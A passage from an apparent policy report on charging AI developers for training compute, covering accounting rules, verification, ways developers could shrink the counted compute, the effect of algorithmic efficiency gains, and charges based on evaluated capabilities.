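Even a well-chosen threshold applies to more models as computing gets cheaper. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 10^26. A charge with a fixed threshold would therefore apply to many models far behind the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold would exempt these models, but they may be no less dangerous than the ones the state first meant to charge for.

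Chips can do arithmetic with whole numbers as well as floating-point numbers. The American rules count whole-number operations, but the European text does not mention them. Heim and Koessler suggest using the word "operations" alone. If a charge covered only floating-point operations, developers could save money by switching to whole numbers.

### What an account should include

Heim and Koessler do not consider the exact counting method critical for a threshold, because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals only six months of growth. Under a charge on every operation, the same error would double or halve the bill.

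*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes more detailed rules in the form of seven principles. The principles are designed for thresholds, but a tax authority would face most of the same problems.

Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project. This includes compute for generating data, training other models to help with the work and trying out versions that are later discarded. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations.

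Counting experiments as well as final training runs could make the base several times larger. Press reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more in total to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. A failed experiment does not itself produce a dangerous model, so counting it makes the charge track risk less closely. But if the state leaves experiments out, developers will have a reason to describe as much of their training as possible as experimental.

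The second principle exempts models and data that are already freely available, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. Casper and colleagues suggest an exception for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and leave the compute already used out of its total.

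Under the third principle, developers could exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national-security risks. A charge needs this exemption to avoid taxing safety work, but developers would have a strong incentive to overuse it, because every exempt operation saves them money. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful, and Casper and colleagues would require a justification that auditors can check.

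Under two other principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, such as when they buy another company's model outputs. They would also have to explain their estimates and exemptions in itemised reports, much as companies do in financial accounts.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and money, because developers can partly substitute one for the other. Paying people to write training text, for example, costs more than generating it with a model but uses no compute. A charge on compute alone would therefore encourage developers to hire writers, which would not make the finished model safer. Their last principle is to revise the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. That may be too often for a tax, since a training run can take months to plan and carry out.

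Some model designs need their own counting rules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Hooker points out that the laws did not say whether to count all the experts or only those in use at one time, and recommends counting all of them. A charge on the operations that chips actually perform would cover all the experts without a special rule, because different tokens train different experts. Estimating those operations with the formula for dense models requires the number of parameters active for each token, because the total would greatly overstate the work.

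### Who can check the count

Existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify those figures.

The best current evidence of training compute comes from cloud companies' billing records. An auditor could multiply the billed chip-hours by a realistic chip speed and compare the result with the developer's own calculation. This doesn't work for developers that own their data centres, and a customer that divides its work among several providers can hide the total unless the providers share their records.

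An auditor who counts chip-hours also doesn't know what the chips were doing. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. For a tax, the auditor would also need to separate safety work from other work on the same chips. A charge on all AI computing would be easier to verify than one on training alone, but it would include inference and so be partly a charge on use.

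Chips could eventually count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari reports an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In the first years of a charge, the state would have to rely on company records, audits and penalties, as it does for most business taxes.

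### Ways to shrink the bill

Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. A charge would make some of them less attractive and others more attractive. The table shows the effect on a developer that wants a model as capable as one trained from scratch with 10^26 operations. At a rate of $1 per 10^18 operations, the developer would normally owe $100 million.

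| Method | Possible saving in counted compute | Bill | Rule that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model, if the state ignores fine-tuning of up to 15% of the original run | About 13% | $87 million | Count all the developer's fine-tuning |
| Distil the model from another one | Up to 90% | $10 million | Count the other model too, or raise the student's count to match the saving |
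| Expand a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% | $24 million to $80 million | Count both stages and adjust for the saving |
| Use about 1,000 times more inference compute | About 99% | $1 million | Add the training compute that the extra inference replaces |

The savings are rough estimates from particular experiments, many on small models. The first row also assumes that an operation in fine-tuning improves the model as much as one in pre-training.

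**Fine-tuning.** Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which they calculate is about the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's loss. But they cite a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute, so fine-tuning below that threshold is not always harmless. The original developer could easily count all of its own fine-tuning, but counting everyone else's is impractical because by the end of 2024 one website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. At the rate in the table, someone who fine-tuned a model with 10^20 operations would owe $100, which might not cover the cost of collecting it.

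In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. If a threshold applies only to released models, a company could train a large teacher in secret and release only the student. A charge on every training operation removes the advantage of doing this because the company pays for both models, provided the state learns about the teacher.

Distillation is harder to charge for when the teacher model belongs to another developer. The student's developer then pays only for the student's compute, and if the teacher comes from a country without the charge, nobody pays for the teacher's. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a compute threshold ten times lower for distilled models. The equivalent for a charge is to multiply the student's counted compute by ten, but this would often be too much. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with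 60% less compute, so a multiplier of 2.5 would have been enough, and a multiplier of ten would have made the charge four times too high.

The alternative is to count the teacher's own training. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the teacher for part of V3's training. However, DeepSeek had built R1 from an earlier stage of V3, so adding the two models' full totals would count much of the work twice.

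**Other reuse and expansion.** Developers can also use trained models to speed up reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a new model taught by several specialised models matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. If the state counted only the compute used after expansion, the developer could also avoid the charge on the original training, but a cumulative count prevents that.

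Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. In mathematics and programming, a far larger increase can replace 99.9% to 99.99%.

Whether this saves money depends on how much people use the model. On their round figures, a model trained with 10^26 operations would normally need about 10^12 operations per answer token. A model trained with 10^24 operations would need 10^11, or 10^14 after a thousandfold increase in inference compute. The smaller model therefore saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses about 10^14 more for each token of the final answer. Without a charge, it is cheaper only until it has produced about a trillion answer tokens. If a charge made training operations 11 times as expensive and left inference untaxed, it would stay cheaper until about 11 trillion.

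Using extra inference in place of training compute is a poor way to avoid the charge on a popular chatbot, but it works well for a developer that uses its model internally for a few very valuable tasks. It would also suit an attacker who needs only one plan to work. Pistillo and Villalobos would add the extra inference to the training count, but when training ends, nobody knows how much the model will use. If the weights are public, the developer may never know.

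A cumulative count of every operation solves the problems that come from dividing the work into stages, but not those that come from methods that actually need fewer training operations. To account for such methods, the state would have to estimate how much compute the developer would have needed without them, which means judging how capable the model is. The count would then no longer be simple and objective, which were the main reasons for choosing it.

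A charge would also encourage developers to find more ways to use less training compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds already give companies another reason to do this. A charge on every operation would give the same reason to companies far below a threshold.

### What a higher price does to safety

Safety work also uses compute, so a higher price for compute may lead a developer to train a less capable model, do less safety work, or both. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model this choice as a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The better a developer performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win a fixed prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms every developer.

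The model has two main equations:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. A and B are constants, and θ determines how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

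When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α / β

Suppose the higher price makes a developer halve its compute for both safety and capability. Less safety compute makes the system more dangerous, but its lower capability makes it easier to make safe. Together, these effects multiply the odds of avoiding disaster by 0.5^(α − θβ).

Let α and β both be 0.5, and suppose the odds of avoiding disaster start at nine to one. If θ is 1.5, a charge that halves compute raises those odds by 19%, and the chance of avoiding disaster increases from 90% to 91.5%. If θ is 0.5, the same charge lowers the odds by 16%, and the chance drops to 88.3%.

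Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is more likely, but they do not measure θ. There is also much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. They solved the model for many sets of values rather than proving their results in general, and developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. The model shows that making compute more expensive could make a disaster more likely, but it cannot predict the effect of a real charge.

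The exemption for safety work makes this less likely. Suppose θ is 0.5 again, but the state taxes only performance compute, and the developer halves it while leaving its safety compute unchanged. By the same formula, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19% instead of falling by 16%. This calculation ignores how rivals would react and assumes that an auditor can tell safety work from performance work, but it suggests that the exemption could determine whether a charge on compute does more good than harm.

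Price differences between developers also matter. When Jensen and colleagues lowered the price for only one of two developers, safety at first got worse unless θ was low. It improved only when the discount was so large that the other developer could hardly compete and the favoured one was free to be careful. A charge in one country likewise gives developers elsewhere a relative discount. If the charge is modest, it could therefore intensify the race without giving any developer enough of a lead to slow down.

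## What do gains in algorithmic efficiency do to a charge on compute?

A developer can save operations on one project through distillation or by starting from a model that took less compute to train, but savings also build up across the industry. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, so an equally capable model takes less compute each year. Under a fixed charge per operation, developers therefore pay less each year for the same level of danger, even if none of them tries to avoid the charge.

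### How fast the charge shrinks

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. If the capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C / g^t

At a fixed rate per operation, the charge on the capability also falls by a factor of g each year. If the charge applies only to models trained with at least T operations, developers can reach the capability without paying anything after

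log(C / T) / log(g) years

The table applies this to a dangerous capability that now takes 10^26 operations, at the earlier rate of $1 per 10^18 operations. The last column assumes a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Charge today | After one year | After two years | Time until the capability drops below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
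| 3 | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | 2.1 years |
| 6 | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million | 1.3 years |
| 16 | $100 million | $6 million | $0.4 million | 0.8 years |

A charge that rises more than in proportion to compute shrinks even faster as algorithms improve. In a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale would tax each training run on its data and number of parameters, which comes close to taxing compute. They considered a steeply rising fee because it would spare small models and make very large ones unaffordable. But if a new method halves the number of parameters needed for a dangerous model, a $1 trillion fee proportional to parameters falls to $500 billion, which is still more than anyone could pay, while a steep fee might fall by a factor of a million. Even a charge on the square of compute would fall from $100 million to $1.2 million in two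 years at g = 3. This is a problem for the state, because the main reason for a steep charge is that most of the danger probably comes from the largest models.

A charge per operation cancels part of the gain from cheaper chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. At the rental cost of $70 million mentioned earlier, 10^26 operations would cost $170 million including the charge. If the rental cost halves in two years, the total falls to $135 million, a drop of 21%, compared with 50% without the charge. Better methods keep their full gain because they reduce the rental cost and the charge together.

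### Why estimates of the gain differ

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N and D are a model's parameters and training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows by a fixed percentage every year to represent better methods. A, B, α and β are constants. The fit finds the growth rates that best explain why newer models have lower loss than older ones of the same size. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two growth rates add. If better methods make both parameters and data twice as effective every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

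"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, which makes g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, roughly 2.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months. After two years, the $100 million charge would fall to $3.6 million if the halving time were 5 months and to $30 million if it were 14 months.

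This estimate covers pre-training only. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and methods of using a finished model have all improved since, and newer estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single scale of capability and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly consistent with earlier work. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence points to efficiency growing several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. The table uses 6, a round number from this range. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

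Other estimates are closer to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This agreement offers only limited support, since the first figure is a guess and the second is based on the cost of running models rather than training them.

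The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has achieved it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a median estimate of 16× per year. It forecasts about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×. At the ends of that range, the $100 million charge would fall to $50 million or to $500,000 in a single year.

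A commenter on the full post thought these figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on published tests and partly because later models are more often trained in step-by-step reasoning. A model tuned to the test may be less dangerous than the older model it matches, so the charge for a given level of danger may have fallen less than the scores suggest. Training in reasoning does make a model more capable, and if that lets a developer use less training compute, it lowers the charge, even though the model may need more compute each time someone uses it.

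Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that estimates for image recognition could differ about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. An old method can often reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an enormous amount to match the best current results, so a new method appears to save far more on difficult targets. Dangerous capabilities are likely to be difficult targets, at least when they first appear. This is some reason to take the higher estimates seriously, but not enough to choose a number for a tax law.

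### Gains that depend on scale

A single value of g may not exist. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. They removed modern components from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and published estimates for the others added less than another factor of ten.

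To look for the missing gains, they trained models of different sizes using the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which was common before it. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

This happens whenever loss falls faster with compute under the new method. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −a under the old method and −b under the new one. For a run of C operations with the new method, the saving is then proportional to

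C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the saving grows by a factor of about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a method that halves the compute needed at 10^20 operations would cut it by a factor of about 32 at 10^26.

Extrapolating from their results, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, for developers whose compute grew with the industry's. Most of the gain came from the transformer, and much of the rest from dividing compute better between parameters and data. At 10^16 operations, tiny by today's standards, the gain over a decade might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

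These are long extrapolations, because the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. The results also depend heavily on how LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. The historical record can't settle the question either, because when Ho and colleagues let the effect of scale change over time in their 2024 study, the model fitted the data almost as well as their preferred version.

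If efficiency gains depend on scale, the charge on a given capability may shrink more slowly in later years than the table suggests, because each improvement lets developers reach that capability with a smaller training run, where the next improvement saves less. The state would also need a different correction for each size of run, since a correction estimated from the largest runs would overstate small developers' gains.

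### Leaders and followers

Falling compute requirements do not mean that every developer pays less. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of an efficiency improvement: more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more from its existing budget (the performance effect). Leading developers use the performance effect to move ahead, and they also spend more each year.

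Suppose the leader's largest run uses 10^26 operations today and grows fourfold each year, in line with the trend Heim and Koessler report. The follower waits, then reproduces the capability the leader has today.

| Developer | Charge today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $100 million | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Follower, g = 3 | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
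| Follower, g = 6 | $100 million | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |

After two years, the leader pays about 140 times as much as the follower, even at the lower value of g. The leader's charge also understates its model's capability, because building that model with today's methods would have taken nine times as many operations and incurred a charge of $14.4 billion. The fourfold trend may not continue, as the smaller final run for GPT-5 showed, and a leader that relied on better methods alone would get a more dangerous model every year for the same charge.

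The follower's delay depends on its budget. A developer with one-hundredth of the leader's compute could reproduce today's leading capability after 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6. This assumes that both use equally good methods, but leading developers now keep theirs secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep new methods secret, the methods spread mainly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. But a follower doesn't need to train its own model if the leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them.

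### When a shrinking charge is right

A lower charge for followers may be justified. According to the first comment on Sammet and Wale's proposal, risk from AI does not add up the way harm from carbon emissions does. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so each should pay the same price per litre. But the first company to train a new generation of model advances the whole field, and a company that later trains a similar or weaker one adds less risk. On this view, the leader should pay far more than the follower, and a charge on compute roughly achieves this.

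The argument is convincing for dangers that come from advancing the field, such as a race to build a system that nobody can control. It is weaker for misuse, because every additional developer may have poor security or release a model without safeguards. Suppose a careful leader has a 0.1% chance of letting a capability cause a catastrophe. Two years later, 50 followers have the same capability, each with an independent 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 22%, or 220 times the leader's. At g = 3, together they would owe $556 million, less than six times what the leader paid. The probabilities are invented, but they show how followers could together be more dangerous than the leader while each pays very little.

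Whether the charge falls too fast depends on how quickly the capability itself becomes less harmful. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because society may learn to cope with a capability. If the expected harm from one more model with this capability falls by a factor of d each year, then a charge that was right at first will be too low after t years by a factor of

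(g / d)^t

At g = 3 and d = 1.5, the right charge after two years would be $44 million, but the developer would pay $11 million. The charge would stay right only if g and d were equal.

The value of d probably varies a lot between dangers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design. A capability could also become more harmful over time if more people want to misuse it. A charge that shrinks by the same factor for every capability cannot allow for these differences.

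### Charging for effective compute

The most direct fix is to charge for effective compute, as Trout proposes, with an efficiency factor that a government agency would estimate. If the agency knew g, it could multiply the count by g^t and keep the charge on today's capability at $100 million as long as the rate stayed the same.

If an agency gets g wrong, the error grows over time. Suppose it assumes that efficiency triples each year when it actually grows sixfold. After two years, the agency multiplies the count by 9 instead of 36, so the base is a quarter of the correct size and the developer owes $25 million instead of $100 million. The reverse mistake would make the developer owe four times what it should. Regular new estimates would stop the error from growing, but the agency can only measure progress after developers have made it, and even estimates of past progress differ.

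The agency also cannot calculate the factor by combining published improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the efficiency gains from individual inventions, they got a factor of 21.7, but the inventions used together gave a factor of only 7.9. The choice of reference method matters even more. In their example of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models are always about twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. The state would have to write one reference method into law, and that choice could determine most of the bill.

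An industry-wide factor also does not account for differences between developers. If two developers each use 10^26 operations, but one has secret methods that make its compute four times as effective, both owe the same amount even though that developer has a much more capable model. The factor also strengthens the incentive to save operations. Once it reaches 9, the charge on each operation is nine times as high, and a developer that improves faster than the average keeps the full saving.

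If each developer had its own factor, a better method would raise the factor as much as it lowered the number of operations, so the charge would not change. But the state would need to know how efficient each developer's secret methods are. According to Heim and Koessler, checking this may require more confidential information than checking training compute, and publishing the result could reveal a company's progress to its rivals.

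The state could instead test the finished model and estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. Loss is the hardest result to manipulate, but it depends on the text used for the test and is only loosely related to danger. Tests of practical abilities are more closely related to danger but easier to game. Either way, the charge would depend on test performance converted into operations, and nobody would know the exact amount before training ended. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising for companies' internal use, but in 2024 they recommended that regulators not use it yet.

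### Moving the threshold

A state with a threshold could lower it each year by its estimate of g. At g = 6, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. That is less than half the compute Meta used to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

Lowering the threshold keeps the same capabilities subject to the charge, but it does not restore the amount due. The capability that took 10^26 operations would take 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. That is well above the new threshold, but the developer would owe only $2.8 million. To collect $100 million, the state would also have to multiply the rate by 36, which amounts to charging for effective compute.

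A lower threshold also applies to more developers, and Heim and Koessler point out that the cost to start-ups, universities and regulators can be an argument for raising it instead. Raising the threshold of a catastrophe charge for that reason would mean confusing the cost of collecting the charge with the danger of catastrophe.

European law doesn't settle whether a compute threshold should rise or fall as algorithms improve. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, citing both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient hardware doesn't change what a model trained with a given number of operations can do, only who can afford to train it. The act also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that rises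 with the frontier. Ansari reports that the act has no formula for automatic updates, and that one group of researchers recommends raising the threshold to 10^26. At g = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would fall below that new threshold immediately after the next improvement, and its developer would have none of the threshold's extra duties.

### Measuring against the frontier

The state could avoid estimating g by comparing each training run with the largest one so far. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically with the highest-compute model, or stays at a tenth of that model's compute. The comment on Sammet and Wale's proposal suggests a levy on models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading model, in proportion to how far they exceed that level.

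If the largest training run used 10^26 operations, a 30% rule applied to compute would charge its developer for the 7 × 10^25 above the threshold. If the largest run then grew fourfold each year, a new run of 10^26 operations would be exempt within about ten months, even though better methods would make its model more capable than the first.

The table compares the repairs after two years, assuming the true value of g is 6, the follower reproduces today's leading capability, and the leader's run has grown to 1.6 × 10^27 operations.

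| Base | Follower's charge | Leader's charge |
|---|---|---|
| Every operation, with no correction | $2.8 million | $1.6 billion |
| Effective compute, assuming g = 3 | $25 million | $14.4 billion |
| Effective compute, assuming g = 6 | $100 million | $57.6 billion |
| Every operation, for runs above a threshold that falls with g | $2.8 million | $1.6 billion |
| Operations above 30% of the largest run | $0 | $1.1 billion |

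Only a correct adjustment for efficiency keeps the follower's charge at $100 million. It also raises the leader's charge to $57.6 billion, which is right only if expected external harm grows in proportion to effective compute. The frontier rule concentrates the charge on the leader's next advance, so it suits a state that worries mainly about that advance, but it makes the problem worse for a state that worries about the spread of existing capabilities.

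The frontier rule also lets one developer change another's bill. Suppose the leader uses 10^26 operations and a rival uses 6 × 10^25. The rival owes $30 million for the operations above the threshold. If the leader doubles its run, the threshold doubles too, and the rival owes nothing, although its model is as dangerous as before. If foreign runs counted towards the frontier, a run in a country without the charge could exempt domestic developers in the same way. When a new model is more capable than its predecessor but took fewer operations to train, the largest run is no longer the one that produced the most capable model.

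### The reward for using less compute

A charge on compute may also increase g. At the prices used above, a developer that halves the compute for a run of 10^26 operations saves $35 million in rental costs and another $50 million in charges. A $60 million research project that produces this improvement would make money only with the charge.

This effect is welcome with a carbon tax, because a factory that makes the same steel with less carbon does less harm to the climate. A developer that trains the same model with fewer operations uses less electricity, but the model is just as dangerous. The better method may also spread to other developers, including those in countries without a charge. If the extra research raised g from 3 to 3.5, a developer with one-hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up about six months sooner.

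Some people want a price on compute because it rewards efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that the industry's reliance on ever more compute shuts out universities and small companies and increases carbon emissions. They propose tradable permits for the computation that large companies use to run their models. They exclude training because they fear a cap would harm research. They also mention a deposit on the energy used for training, which the state would partly refund to developers that train more efficiently. In a catastrophe charge, such a refund would reward developers for making a dangerous model cheaper to produce.

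Bornstein and Bedi's main evidence for the effect on research is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, and according to Bornstein and Bedi, it developed methods that let it match leading models at a fraction of the cost. The case is suggestive, but nobody knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips. They also report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold without such restrictions, so developers have other reasons to become more efficient.

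Their mathematical model does not settle the matter. In it, a company chooses how many operations to use by weighing a lower loss against a cost of a per operation. Loss is proportional to operations raised to the power −k. A permit price of b reduces the number of operations to this share of the original:

(a / (a + b))^(1 / (k + 1))

If compute rents for $0.70 per 10^18 operations and k is 0.15, adding a charge of $1 per 10^18 operations would lead the company to use 54% fewer operations. In this example k is fixed and the company cannot invent better methods, so it accepts a higher loss. The example therefore shows that a charge on compute reduces its use, but not that it speeds up the discovery of new algorithms.

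Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. If the most important inventions show their value only at large scale, researchers need large runs to discover them, and developers need large runs to benefit from them. Limits on compute might then slow algorithmic progress. A charge high enough to stop the growth of training runs could therefore reduce g, while one that developers can easily afford might increase it. No direct evidence shows which effect would be stronger.

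The state can weaken the reward for efficiency research by counting experimental runs. Suppose a developer needs trial runs of 5 × 10^25 operations in total to find a method that saves the same number on its next model. Without a charge, the trials cost $35 million in rent and save $35 million, so the developer breaks even. If the state charges only for the final run, the trials save $85 million and the developer gains $50 million. If it charges for the trials too, they cost $85 million and the developer breaks even again. This weakens the case for exempting experiments, since an exemption would subsidise the research that shrinks the charge. Counting experiments would not affect research that depends mainly on salaries, which the charge would still make more profitable.

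## Can a charge be levied on evaluated capabilities?

To correct a compute charge for better algorithms, the state eventually has to judge how capable a model is. It could instead test each model for dangerous abilities from the start and set the charge based on the results. A developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the operations would then owe as much as before.

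### From a test result to a sum of money

The simplest method is to sort models into tiers and set a charge for each tier. Some developers already sort their models this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and the more serious Critical, which it applies separately to each type of danger. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but rates none of them High in self-improvement, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research.

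A state could charge, say, $1 billion for a High model and $15 billion for a Critical one. It would need a definition of each tier, evidence for placing a model in a tier, and an estimate of the harm that a typical model in the tier adds. The charge would be coarse, because it would be the same for every version of GPT-5.6, from the flagship, Sol, to a fast and cheap model called Luna.

Two capabilities rated High may also differ greatly in expected harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers may inadvertently set their thresholds for different capabilities at different levels of risk. The state would therefore need to set separate charges for High ratings in cybersecurity and biology.

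The alternative is to multiply a rate by a continuous score, so that a slightly more capable model costs slightly more. A rise from 10% to 20% then costs a developer as much as a rise from 80% to 90%, which assumes that both add the same expected harm. Test designers rarely have a reason to make that true. A percentage score is also capped at 100%, so once a model scores 99%, the charge on a far more capable successor can be only about 1% higher.

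With either method, somebody has to decide how much harm a capability adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend risk models, which trace the steps from a capability to a disaster. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a pandemic that would cost $16 trillion, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. If a model doubles each group's chance, it raises the yearly probability of a pandemic by about

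10 × (2/10,000 − 1/10,000) = 1/1,000

The model therefore adds $16 billion of expected harm a year. If each group's chance had started at 1 in 10 million, the same doubling would add only $16 million. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this point by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A capability test can at best show that a model doubles an attacker's chances, not how many attackers there are or how likely they were to succeed without help. As Koessler and colleagues note, developers know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points, so neither could estimate the risk well alone.

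The answer also depends on what the state compares the model with. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and an attacker who has one of them gains nothing from the other two. If the state compares each model with a world without AI, each adds $16 billion of expected harm, so the developers would together owe $48 billion for $16 billion of expected harm. Nobody would owe anything if the state instead compared each model with a world that already has the other two, because no model would add any harm.

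Koessler and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open, but they worry that if developers include their rivals' expected models in it, all of them could behave recklessly because each expects the others to. Splitting the $16 billion equally, at $5.3 billion per developer, would at least collect the right total. However, a developer that withdrew its model would save $5.3 billion without making anyone safer.

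Under a charge on compute, the state still has to make these judgements when it sets the rate per operation. Capability tiers can hide them too. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that setting a capability threshold involves deciding how much risk to tolerate, even when nobody has stated that decision.

### Closer to the danger than compute

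Training compute matters to an attacker only because of what it enables a model to do. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider capability the better proxy for risk, though still an imperfect one. Under a charge on capability, a specialised biological tool that took little compute to train would still incur a high charge if it was useful for designing pathogens. A distilled model would incur the same charge as an equally capable one trained from scratch, and the state would not have to identify the model it was distilled from.

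The earlier chain of three invented correlations, each of 0.8, gives a rough idea of how much evaluated capability would improve on compute. With a perfect measure of capability, only the last correlation, between capability and risk, would matter, and the share of the possible gain would rise from about a quarter to 64%. If test scores had a correlation of 0.9 with true capability, the share would be 52%. Compute would do equally well only if that correlation fell to about 0.64.

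A charge on capability also lets the developer save money in a more useful way than training with fewer operations. The developer could leave texts about dangerous viruses out of the training data and keep the rest of the model as it was. This will sometimes be expensive, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and could help terrorists develop toxins. The developer would then have to weigh the ability's value to its customers against the charge, which is the choice a corrective tax should present.

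### What a capability test leaves out

Like training compute, a capability score leaves out attackers, their access to the model and society's defences. Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for focusing more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm is. A charge on test scores would have the same flaw. A developer that published its model's weights would pay the same as one that sold an equally capable model only to customers it had vetted.

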